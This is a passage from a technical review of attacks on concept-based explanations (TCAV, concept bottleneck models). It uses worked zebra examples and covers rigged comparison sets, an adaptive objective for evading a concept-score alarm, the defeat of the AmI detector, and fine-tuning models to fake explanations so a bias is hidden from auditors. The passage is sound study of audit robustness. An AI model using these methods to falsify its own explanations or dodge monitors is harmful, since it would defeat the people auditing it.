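With ridge regression, the CAV can also depend on the relative sizes of the two example sets. Ridge regression fits weights to predict 1 for concept examples and −1 for non-concept examples. When its penalty on large weights dominates, the solution is proportional to $n_C\,\hat\mu_C - n_N\,\hat\mu_N$, where $n_C$ and $n_N$ are the sizes of the two sets and $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\mu_N$ are their averages. If the sets are the same size, this is a multiple of PatternCAV. If they aren't, it generally points in a different direction, unless the software also fits a constant term, which restores the difference of means. In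 the two-unit example, where the striped mean is (3, 1) and the non-concept mean is (1, 1), using three times as many non-concept as concept examples without changing either mean would turn the ridge CAV to a multiple of (0, −2) and lower the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.4.

### The worked example with other comparison sets

If the striped pictures stay the same but the non-concept pictures are replaced with others whose mean activation is (4, 1), the CAV becomes (−1, 0). The sensitivity scores of the five zebra images become −1, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, so the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Stripes now seem to count against "zebra", although nobody has edited any of the pictures.

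The table adds three comparison sets. Its last column gives the best accuracy a linear classifier could reach in separating the striped pictures from each comparison set if the units' activations were uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1.

| Non-concept mean | CAV | TCAV score | Magnitude score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), honest | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 84% |
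| (1, 0.45) | (2, 0.55) | 1.0 | 1.01 | 85% |
| (4, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 69% |
| (5, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | −1.0 | 84% |
| (5, 1.55) | (−2, −0.55) | 0 | −1.01 | 85% |

The same striped pictures can thus produce any TCAV score from 0 to 1. Users often check the classifier's accuracy before they trust a CAV, and this check might reveal a problem with the set at (4, 1), which overlaps heavily with the striped pictures. The set at (5, 1) would pass. It is on the other side of the striped pictures but as far from them as the honest set, and accuracy depends on that distance, not on the CAV's direction.

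An attacker who controls only part of the comparison set has a harder task. If a share $q$ of the non-concept examples is replaced with pictures whose mean activation is $\mu'$, the CAV changes from $v$ to $v - q(\mu' - \mu_N)$. An attacker who controls half of the set would need pictures that activate the first unit at more than 5 on average to reverse the honest CAV of (2, 0). An attacker who controls a tenth would need an average above 21, and pictures that extreme may not exist.

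### The attack of Schnoor and colleagues

The 2025 attack covers several classes at once. For each class $k$, the attacker chooses a sign $s_k$, either +1 or −1, which the scores of that class should avoid. Choosing +1 for zebras drives their TCAV score towards 0, and choosing −1 drives it towards 1. The attacker then minimises the number of images with the unwanted sign:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbb{1}\big[\,s_k\, f_l(x)\cdot v > 0\,\big]$$

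The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In practice, Schnoor and colleagues minimise a sigmoid version of this count. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so images whose values are close to changing sign affect the optimisation most, while those far from zero have almost no effect.

The sigmoid only approximates the count, so the two can rank CAVs differently. In the worked example, with +1 as the sign to avoid, the CAV (−2, 0) leaves one of the five sensitivity scores positive, and the sigmoids of its scores add up to 1.46. The CAV (−2, −0.55) leaves none positive, but its total is slightly worse, at 1.48. Making both vectors ten times longer brings the sigmoid closer to the count and ranks the two CAVs correctly.

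The demonstration used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers plotted histograms of the sensitivity scores for images from three classes at one middle layer, under two choices of the three signs. Changing the signs changes the CAV and therefore the TCAV score, which is the share of each histogram that lies above zero. The paper reports no TCAV values from before or after the attack, so the size of the effect is unknown.

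### From a direction to a set of pictures

The attack's formula does not match the score it is supposed to change. The formula multiplies the CAV by an image's activations, whereas a sensitivity score multiplies the CAV by the gradient, so the two products can have opposite signs. For example, if the fifth zebra image has activations (2, 1), the product of those activations and the CAV (−1, 0) is −2, but the image's sensitivity score is 0.1. The mismatch is greater at the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, however the activations are spread.

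The histograms show sensitivity scores as TCAV defines them. The experiment may have used gradients in place of the activations in the formula, or an attack on the activations may have happened to shift the gradient products as well. The published description is consistent with both explanations.

It also does not state which quantity the attacker adjusts to minimise the count. According to the histogram caption, the signs are used to manipulate the CAV, and the attack works on activations, not images. If the optimiser was free to choose the CAV itself, the experiment shows that bad directions exist, which is weaker than showing that a comparison set can produce them.

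The difference-of-means CAV points in any chosen direction $v$ if the non-concept mean is $\mu_C - c\,v$, where $c$ is any positive number. The TCAV score ignores the CAV's length, so $c$ can be small. But Schnoor and colleagues report no images, natural or altered, that would produce the non-concept mean their attack requires. Their 2026 paper, which proposes a smoother version of the TCAV score, does not revisit the attack.

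Token pushing is one way to make such images, since PGD could move non-concept pictures towards $\mu_C - c\,v$ just as it moves concept pictures. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

### Selecting instead of altering

An attacker with a large photo collection may not need to alter anything. For a difference-of-means CAV, the magnitude score can be written as

$$\text{Magnitude} = \bar g\cdot\hat\mu_C - \bar g\cdot\hat\mu_N$$

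where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the explained images. Each candidate picture with activations $a$ therefore affects the score only through the number $\bar g\cdot a$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker ranks the collection by this number and takes the pictures at the top. To raise it, the attacker takes those at the bottom. The procedure needs access to the model's gradients but only one pass of each candidate through the network.

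In the worked example, $\bar g$ is (0.5, 0.02). The striped pictures average 1.52 on this measure and the unmanipulated comparison set averages 0.52, so the magnitude score is the difference, 1.0. The score turns negative if the pictures chosen for comparison average more than 1.52. It would take an experiment to find out whether a real collection holds enough such pictures without visible stripes, and no published test seems to have replaced only the comparison images with other real ones.

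The closest evidence is in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, using two ordinary photo datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, although the vectors detected their concepts well in both datasets. For "rock" the similarity was slightly negative. The datasets supplied both the concept and the non-concept pictures, so the comparison images cannot explain all of the disagreement. The method of fitting may also have contributed. In controlled data, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that difference-of-means CAVs aligned better with the true concept direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, which separated the sets at the expense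 of alignment.

A test on bird photographs is closer to a choice an analyst might make on purpose. Schnoor and colleagues computed directions for ten attributes in two ways. The first pooled all the birds with an attribute and subtracted all those without it. The second took the difference within each species and averaged the results, so that a species in which the attribute is common could not dominate. The resulting shares of positive sensitivities often differed considerably, and they describe the choice of reference as a modelling decision of its own. The disagreement persisted with more examples and became easier to see as the random scatter shrank. Both sides of the contrast changed again, so the test does not isolate the effect of the non-concept examples.

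Even without bad intent, groups sorted by one concept can differ mainly in others. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built a control classifier to detect a blue-whitish veil, a sign that doctors look for in skin lesions. They trained it on the quarters of their images with the highest and lowest veil labels. Because almost every label was close to zero, the groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessel structures. A CAV fitted to these groups would have mixed up the concepts in the same way. After pairing images that were alike on the other six concepts, they got groups for four other signs that differed by more than 2 standard deviations in the intended concept and by less than 0.16 in any other.

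### Why a chosen set is hard to police

An auditor cannot detect selective choice of comparison examples by checking the files against a trusted copy, because every file is genuine. There is also no agreed standard for choosing the examples. Kim and colleagues suggest random photos. The tests in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) use random images of the kind the network was trained on, those in *Probing the Probes* (2025) use images without the concept, and *ConEx* (2026) uses examples of other concepts as negatives. In one experiment, Schnoor and colleagues contrast "blue" with pure noise. All of these choices are defensible, but they can produce different CAVs.

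A developer who wants stripes to look unimportant to a zebra classifier could use photographs of horses and antelopes on grassland as the comparison set, and present this as a careful control for habitat. The score would measure whether stripes favour "zebra" more than hooves and grass do, so it could be low even if the network relies heavily on stripes. In effect, the developer would be running relative TCAV and presenting it as the ordinary test. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data that resemble the model's training data, but these photographs would probably meet that recommendation.

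Requiring many examples or many random sets does not help much either. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept and uses 100 random sets. These numbers reduce scatter, but if every set comes from a pool with mean (4, 1), each run still gives a score near 0.2, and Kim and colleagues' significance test confirms that stripes count against "zebra". *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that CAVs stabilize as the number of random examples grows, but the theorem assumes that those examples come from one fixed distribution and gives no protection if an attacker has chosen that distribution.

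Averaging over many runs does remove the benefit of a cruder trick, which is redrawing random sets from an unmanipulated pool until one gives a convenient result. Even without averaging, the best of a thousand draws would lower the magnitude score only from 1.0 to about 0.77, given 50 non-concept pictures and the variances assumed above. Concepts of weak or doubtful importance are more vulnerable, because the TCAV score counts signs and a small turn of the CAV can change many of them.

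An auditor with independent random photographs can also check whether the concept pictures lie farther along the CAV than those photographs do. With the CAV (−1, 0), the striped pictures average −3 and the independent photographs −1, so the supposed direction of stripes ranks ordinary photographs above striped ones, which would expose the reversal. The check would miss the inflated score of 1.0 in the table, because the striped pictures still lie farther along that CAV, at 6.55 against 2.55.

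Dropping the comparison set would prevent this manipulation. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes a variant that averages the activations of the concept examples alone, to reduce the influence of the comparison examples. But the average then includes whatever all images have in common. In the worked example, using the striped mean (3, 1) as the CAV gives a TCAV score of 0.8, and so does using the mean of the random photographs, (1, 1).

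## Altering the images being explained

An attacker who cannot access the concept examples, the comparison set or the model may still be able to alter the explained images. The attacker can make the network assign an image to a different class, which changes the concept score as a side effect, or can change only the explanation and keep the predicted class, so that the model's output looks normal. There appears to be no published attack of the second kind on TCAV, but an argument from calculus and experiments with related methods give reason to take it seriously.

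### Pictures that the network mistakes for zebras

In an appendix to the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues used a one-step gradient attack to alter noise images and photographs of things other than zebras so that the network classified them as zebras. The altered images' concept scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra images. The appendix plots the scores for stripes but doesn't quantify the difference.

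A low stripe score may be correct for an altered image. If the network classifies a patch of noise as a zebra, stripes may well have played no part. The score misleads when the altered image is included in a set meant to represent zebras. This can happen if the auditor selects the images to explain by the network's prediction, as Brown and Kvinge did. Suppose 100 real zebra images give a TCAV score of 0.8, and an attacker adds 25 adversarial images with no positive sensitivities. The score falls to 80/125, or 0.64. An attacker could also remove the zebra images most sensitive to stripes from the set by making the network misclassify them. Selecting images by a label that a person has checked prevents both attacks.

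### A strange score as an alarm

Kim and colleagues suggested that a system might use the difference to flag images whose concept scores look unusual for their predicted class.

Later work gives the idea some support. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 400 photographs from eight classes on five ImageNet networks and compared the activations before and after. The activations differed more in deeper layers. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 under PGD. Concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the activations also changed, and strong attacks replaced some of them. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) tested a detector based on such shifts. In one test on handwritten digits, the detector caught every adversarial image and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of clean ones. But two rival detectors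 also caught all the adversarial images, so the test was probably easy.

None of this tells us how the alarm would cope with an attacker who knows about it. A one-step attack makes no effort to keep the concept scores normal. In the experiments of Mikriukov and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, altered the fewest concepts in all five networks. An adaptive attacker could go further and write the alarm into the objective:

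$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, \text{zebra}) + \lambda \sum_{c}\big(S_c(x+\delta) - s_c\big)^2$$

Here $S_c$ is the image's sensitivity score for concept $c$, $s_c$ is a typical value for real zebras, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to evading the alarm. An alarm that monitors 20 concepts imposes 20 conditions, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust. The attack might still fail within a small $\varepsilon$, but I know of no reason to expect the alarm to detect it, and nobody appears to have run the experiment.

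A similar detector for face recognition, Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI, 2018), has already failed. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses. It then builds a copy of the network with those neurons strengthened and the others weakened, and rejects a photograph if the two networks disagree. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to zero for untargeted attacks without adapting the attack. He kept generating adversarial images for the original network until the second network happened to make the same mistake.

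Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, replied that the outcome depends on a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the facial neurons. They reproduced Carlini's result at the default value of 60, but at 5 AmI detected all the images that had fooled it. However, those images had been selected for fooling AmI at 60, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the attack at 5. They also needed different values for different attacks, from 8 to 19, to match AmI's published detection rates, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect. AmI monitors individual neurons rather than CAVs, so its failure suggests that the TCAV alarm could also fail but does not test it directly.

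*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) takes another approach and perturbs the concept and random examples before it computes the CAV.

### How far a small change can move one image's score

Now suppose that the attacker wants to keep the class. Let $a$ be an image's activations at layer $l$, $g$ the gradient of the class logit there, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope in the gradient changes as each activation changes. Altering the image moves its activations by some small amount $d$. The gradient becomes approximately $g + Hd$. The CAV stays the same, because the explained images play no part in computing it. The new sensitivity score is therefore

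$$S(a+d) \approx S(a) + v^\top H d$$

If $d$ can point in any direction but has length at most $r$, the largest possible change is $r\,\|Hv\|$, which the attacker gets by moving the activations along $Hv$ or directly against it. On this approximation, the attacker can change the sign of the sensitivity once $r$ exceeds $|S(a)|/\|Hv\|$. A strongly curved model has large second derivatives, so a small change in the activations is enough. If the logit were a linear function of the activations, $H$ would be zero and no change to the image could change the score.

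To keep the predicted class, the attacker can choose a $d$ at right angles to $g$, which leaves the zebra logit unchanged to a first approximation. In a layer with thousands of units, ruling out one direction will usually restrict the attacker only slightly.

The fourth zebra image in the worked example had the gradient (0.3, −1) and, with the CAV (2, 0), a sensitivity of 0.6. Suppose its second derivatives are

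$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the attacker moves its activations by (−0.2, −0.06). The gradient becomes (−0.02, −1.4) and the sensitivity −0.04, so stripes now seem to count slightly against "zebra" for this image. The zebra logit rises by only 0.044. With second derivatives a tenth as large, the same step would lower the sensitivity only to 0.536.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The second derivatives of these units are zero almost everywhere, and the network's gradient jumps when units switch on or off. For such networks, the formula describes a smoothed version of the model, in which many small jumps act like curvature. An attacker who runs PGD on the sensitivity score would also need a smoothed version, because the exact second derivatives give no direction in which to change the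 image.

The choice of layer has two opposing effects. The layers before $l$ determine how large a $d$ the attacker can produce from a small change in pixels, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that attacks disturb deep layers most. The layers after $l$ determine the curvature. At the last hidden layer there is usually no curvature, so the sensitivity cannot change, however much the activations do. But the TCAV score at that layer is all-or-nothing, which makes it a poor choice for an audit.

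The curvature argument comes from work on saliency maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (posted in 2017, published in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that imperceptible noise in an image can distort these maps. An early draft of the TCAV paper by Kim and colleagues cited this result among the weaknesses of saliency maps, although TCAV's own sensitivity scores also depend on gradients. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the curvature of the network's output and proposed smoothing the ReLU units to reduce it. Researchers later attacked concept-based explanations as well. Brown and Kvinge attacked the concept examples with token pushing, while others attacked the images being explained.

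### One image or a whole class

Because each of the $N$ explained images counts equally in the TCAV score, altering $k$ of them can move it by at most

$$|\Delta\,\text{TCAV}|_{\max} = \frac{k}{N}$$

In the worked example, flipping the fourth image lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6, which is the largest change the bound allows (1/5). The magnitude score falls from 1.0 to about 0.87. To lower a TCAV score from 0.8 to a neutral 0.5, an attacker must flip 30 images out of 100, or 300 out of 1,000. Someone who can upload only a few photographs to a public service is unlikely to flip that many, but a developer who supplies the whole test set can alter every image, so the bound offers no protection in that case.

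Repeating TCAV with fresh non-concept examples makes the attack somewhat harder. Each run produces its own CAV, so the altered image has to give the wrong sign for most of them. The attacker would do best to aim at the average CAV, because the CAVs from individual runs vary around it.

When an explanation covers a single image, as when a doctor asks why a model graded one scan as severe, $N$ is 1 and one successful alteration reverses the result. Single-image scores are questionable even without an attacker. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) points out that TCAV's sensitivity score is a linear approximation to the later layers. It found that TCAV could not measure a concept's effect on individual images, whereas a score that accounts for the non-linearity could.

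### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have tested class-preserving attacks on concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts an image shows and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The list of predicted concepts is the model's explanation. It is not an importance score like TCAV's, but an attacker can also falsify it by altering the image.

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that change the predicted concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same and every pixel change within a set limit. An erasure attack removes concepts that the model had detected, an introduction attack adds ones it had not, and a confounding attack does both. In one example, the model gives an altered knee X-ray the same arthritis grade as the original but now reports severe bone spurs,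 which might lead a doctor to prescribe unnecessary drugs or surgery.

Sinha and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, birds with 112, and knee X-rays with 10. They skipped images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. The table shows the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack changed. In joint training, the model learns concepts and classes together, while in sequential training it learns the concepts first and keeps them fixed as it learns the classes. The hybrid method, which they introduced, trains the concept part alone for half the time and then the whole model.

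| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary adversarial attack, whose objective ignores the concept scores, changed at most 4 per cent of the targeted concepts in the jointly trained models. An attacker therefore has to target the concepts directly, which can change more than half of them in most of the undefended models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that jointly trained models are more vulnerable because their concepts can pick up spurious correlations with the class.

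Their defence is a form of adversarial training. A gradient attack repeatedly alters each image to make its predicted concepts as wrong as possible, and the model then learns to predict the right concepts for the altered image. This clearly helps against erasure but helps less against confounding. For birds, the overlap between the concept lists before and after the attack (the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in at least one list) was 0.20 for the undefended joint model and 0.54 for the defended hybrid one, so nearly half of the defended model's combined list still differed.

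The attacks were run directly on the defended models, which is a fairer test than reusing old adversarial images. But the main paper doesn't report a different kind of attack that could show whether the very low rate for X-rays reflects real robustness or a failure of the attack's gradients. Adversarial training also protects best against perturbations like those used in training.

Other work examines whether a bottleneck makes the predicted class more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting answers partly to different measurements. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models kept their predicted classes better under weak to moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues measured whether the concepts stayed the same. A model can keep its predicted class while its concepts change. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary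 classifiers with bottleneck models built from CAV-like directions. They made random changes to generated images, which give little evidence about the worst an attacker could do. On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its predicted class more often at every strength, but only one of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable.

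Language models have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers often interpret these features as concepts. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that tiny changes to the input could manipulate the features in most of the scenarios tested, without much effect on the language model's own activations. The weakness in that case is mainly in the autoencoder, so making the language model smoother might not fix it.

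### SPECTRA's reported gain

According to the abstract of *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026), SPECTRA, a newer defence for bottleneck models, raises the smallest perturbation needed for a successful attack from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2 per cent of the original model's. The experiment used 15 bird species and 312 concepts. The researchers varied the defence's strength, and no single setting produced both results.

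| Strength of defence | Accuracy | Required perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

At the recommended strength of 0.083, the model loses little accuracy and the required perturbation is 14.30, about 31 times the original value. The model whose required perturbation reaches 4,249.58 loses more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

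The perturbation in the table is also not a change to an image. It is a distance in the space of predicted concepts, which the paper calculates with a formula. For a linear final layer with weights $w$ and constants $b$, the distance from a concept list $c$ of class $y$ to the boundary with a rival class $t$ is

$$\|\delta_{\min}\| = \frac{(w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

Each predicted concept lies between 0 and 1, so no two lists of 312 concepts can be more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. A distance of 4,249 therefore puts the boundary far outside the region of possible concept lists. For at least some pairs of classes, one class scores higher than the other whatever concepts the model detects, so the model can never predict the lower-scoring class. Training could cause this because SPECTRA rewards a large distance, and under the formula the distance grows without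 limit as the two classes' concept weights become nearly identical and the constants determine which class scores higher. The steep fall in accuracy fits this explanation. Even a distance of 14.30 is about four fifths of the greatest possible distance between two concept lists.

Gradient masking can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The model's gradients become useless to the attacker, but another attack could still find harmful perturbations. Masking cannot have inflated the figures in the table, because they come from a formula and not from an attack on pixels. But it could affect the paper's further claim that attacks on SPECTRA become computationally infeasible. The evidence for that claim from actual images is one PGD attack and one noise attack, each on a single photograph. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* reports no adaptive attack and no check for masking, such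 as an attack that works without gradients.

SPECTRA also addresses a different threat from the one Sinha and colleagues studied. It is meant to stop changes in the concepts from changing the class. Its added training term uses the annotated concepts, not the predicted ones, so it acts directly only on the final layer and does not make the predicted concepts harder to alter. It might even be easier for an attacker to falsify the concepts without changing the class, since the class now depends less on them.

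## Altering the model itself

A developer can leave every picture in an audit untouched and change the network instead. Model manipulation starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on two goals at once. For a network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

The first term penalises wrong or altered predictions. The second penalises explanations that differ from the ones the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because the manipulation changes the model's weights, it can also falsify explanations of pictures the developer has never seen.

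No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model to produce misleading scores from TCAV or another CAV-based method. The case that such an attack is possible rests on argument and on analogy with saliency maps. However, two teams did lower TCAV scores by fine-tuning their models to remove biases.

### Experiments on saliency maps

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for making an unfair model look fair through its explanations. Its algorithm, LaundryML, does not change the unfair model. It searches for a simple set of rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions but looks fairer, which the developer can then present as the explanation. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studied the trade-off between how fair such a substitute looks and how many of the original decisions it reproduces. An auditor can avoid this trick by computing explanations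 directly from the model, but can still be misled if the developer alters the model itself.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagined a developer who finds that an income predictor is biased and hides the bias from regulators instead of fixing it. They fine-tuned a small income classifier so that race and sex no longer appeared important, with almost no change in accuracy.

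Heo and colleagues ran their main experiments on three ImageNet networks with two kinds of saliency map, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM is more similar to TCAV, because both use the gradient of a class output with respect to a hidden layer's activations. LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. One attack made the maps highlight the frame of every picture, another suppressed the pixels that the original map had ranked highest, and a third moved the map's centre of mass. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 validation images on which each attack succeeded, by thresholds the researchers set themselves.

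| Attack | Grad-CAM, VGG19 | Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM, DenseNet121 | LRP, VGG19 | LRP, ResNet50 | LRP, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Suppress the top pixels | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Move the centre | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |

Replacing one specific explanation with another was harder. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. With LRP, the swap worked about 95 per cent of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50 and never on DenseNet121.

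Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points across the 24 altered networks, with losses ranging from 0.2 to 3.1 points. An auditor who sees only the altered network would probably not notice a loss of this size.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had changed what the networks relied on, which would make the new maps correct. They disturbed parts of the images in the order of importance given by the maps. When they followed the original network's maps, both networks' predictions deteriorated at almost the same rate. Following the altered network's maps did less damage than a random order. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the picture, and its maps were wrong. They ran this test on one network and one attack.

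Adding noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation, and a network trained to resist adversarial images was also vulnerable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image, was more resistant. Convincingly falsifying its maps lowered the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) by about 10 per cent. Scores that use finite steps instead of gradients might also be more resistant.

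### Why the data leave gradients free

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. Real pictures are a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and training determines a network's outputs only there. A gradient also contains slopes in directions that lead away from real pictures, and the training data barely constrain those slopes.

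Their theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Then, for any classifier with bounded slopes and any suitably scaled target explanation, another classifier exists that gives identical outputs on the whole surface but has a gradient that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$.

A loan example makes the idea concrete. A bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity

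$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add it 1,000 times over without changing a single decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender now looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers so that their saliency maps showed the number 42 regardless of the input image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, and the class probabilities stayed nearly the same. A single altered network produced false maps under three gradient-based methods. The experiments used small images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the changes in accuracy and probabilities might not be as small for larger images.

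Anders and colleagues also proposed a defence, which removes the part of the gradient that points away from the data. In the loan example, this gives the original and altered models identical explanations. For images, the defender has to estimate which directions belong to the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. They also tested the defence against an adaptive attack by training networks to falsify the corrected explanations directly. The corrected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones.

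### Two models that agree on every zebra

The same argument applies to TCAV, with activations in place of pixels. Suppose layer $l$ has two units and every zebra image activates both equally, because stripes on a real animal raise both. If one model uses the first unit as its zebra logit and another uses the second, the two models give the same zebra logit for every zebra image.

The concept examples are close-ups of striped texture. They raise only the first unit, so the CAV is (2, 0). The table compares it with a CAV of (1, 1), which points along the line the zebra images lie on.

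| Zebra logit | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (2, 0) | Sensitivity with CAV (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Second unit | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

With the CAV (2, 0), the magnitude score is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second, and the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. Yet stripes on a zebra raise both models' logits equally. The second model's score of 0 is correct for texture close-ups, which don't change its logit, but misleading for stripes on zebras, which the auditor wanted to know about.

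More generally, a developer can add any multiple $\lambda$ of the difference between the two units to the zebra logit without changing it for these images. If $g$ is the original gradient, $v$ the CAV and $n = (1, -1)$, the new sensitivity is

$$\tilde S = g \cdot v + \lambda\, n \cdot v$$

With $\lambda = -1$, the first model becomes the second. With $\lambda = -2$, the sensitivity for the CAV (2, 0) is −2, so stripes seem to count against "zebra". For the CAV (1, 1), $n \cdot v$ is zero, so $\lambda$ has no effect on the sensitivity.

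Real activations scatter around such a line, so hiding a concept also shifts the logits, which limits what the developer can do. If the CAV were (2, 1.8), close to the direction of the data, the first model's sensitivity would again be 2, but reducing it to zero would take $\lambda = -10$. The logit of an image whose two units differed by 0.1 would then shift by 1, which might change the prediction. With the CAV (2, 0), hiding the concept shifts that image's logit by only 0.1.

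There is therefore more room for manipulation when the concept examples look unlike the class images than when the CAV lies along a direction in which real data vary. The striped pictures in Brown and Kvinge's zebra experiment came from a texture dataset, and such textures could give a CAV that points partly away from photographs of animals. How far typical CAVs do so is an open question, and the answer affects how serious the threat is. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that fine-tuning a particular network will find it.

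### A shift that no prediction reveals

One kind of manipulation leaves every prediction unchanged, even for unusual inputs. Classifiers usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but can change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily.

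*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with Grad-CAM on a picture containing a soccer ball. The altered network's logits depended strongly on units at one position in its final pooling layer. This changed the Grad-CAM map computed from the logits but not the one computed from the probabilities.

TCAV as Kim and colleagues defined it is vulnerable too, because it also uses the gradients of logits. Suppose the zebra logit equals the first unit and the horse logit is always 0. With the CAV (2, 0), the sensitivity for zebra is 2. If the developer subtracts the first unit from both logits, the sensitivity becomes 0 for zebra and −2 for horse. An auditor who checks only the zebra class would conclude that stripes do not matter. Using a CAV that follows the data does not prevent this, because the shift can cancel the sensitivity in any direction.

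This manipulation is also easy to block. The difference between the zebra and horse sensitivities is still 2, so an auditor can compare classes or differentiate the loss instead of a single logit. The official TCAV code already differentiates the loss, so this shift doesn't affect it. Neither method helps against the manipulation in the two-model example, which changes only the zebra logit.

### Fine-tuning that lowered TCAV scores

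The closest evidence comes from work on removing biases. In *From Hope to Safety* (2023), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues trained networks on images in which an artefact appeared in only one class, so that the networks learned to use it as a shortcut. The artefact was extra brightness in hand X-rays, a timestamp in photographs and, in pictures of skin lesions, a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values.

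They then computed a CAV for the artefact, $h$, and fine-tuned each network for ten passes through the data with an added penalty on the squared sensitivity:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

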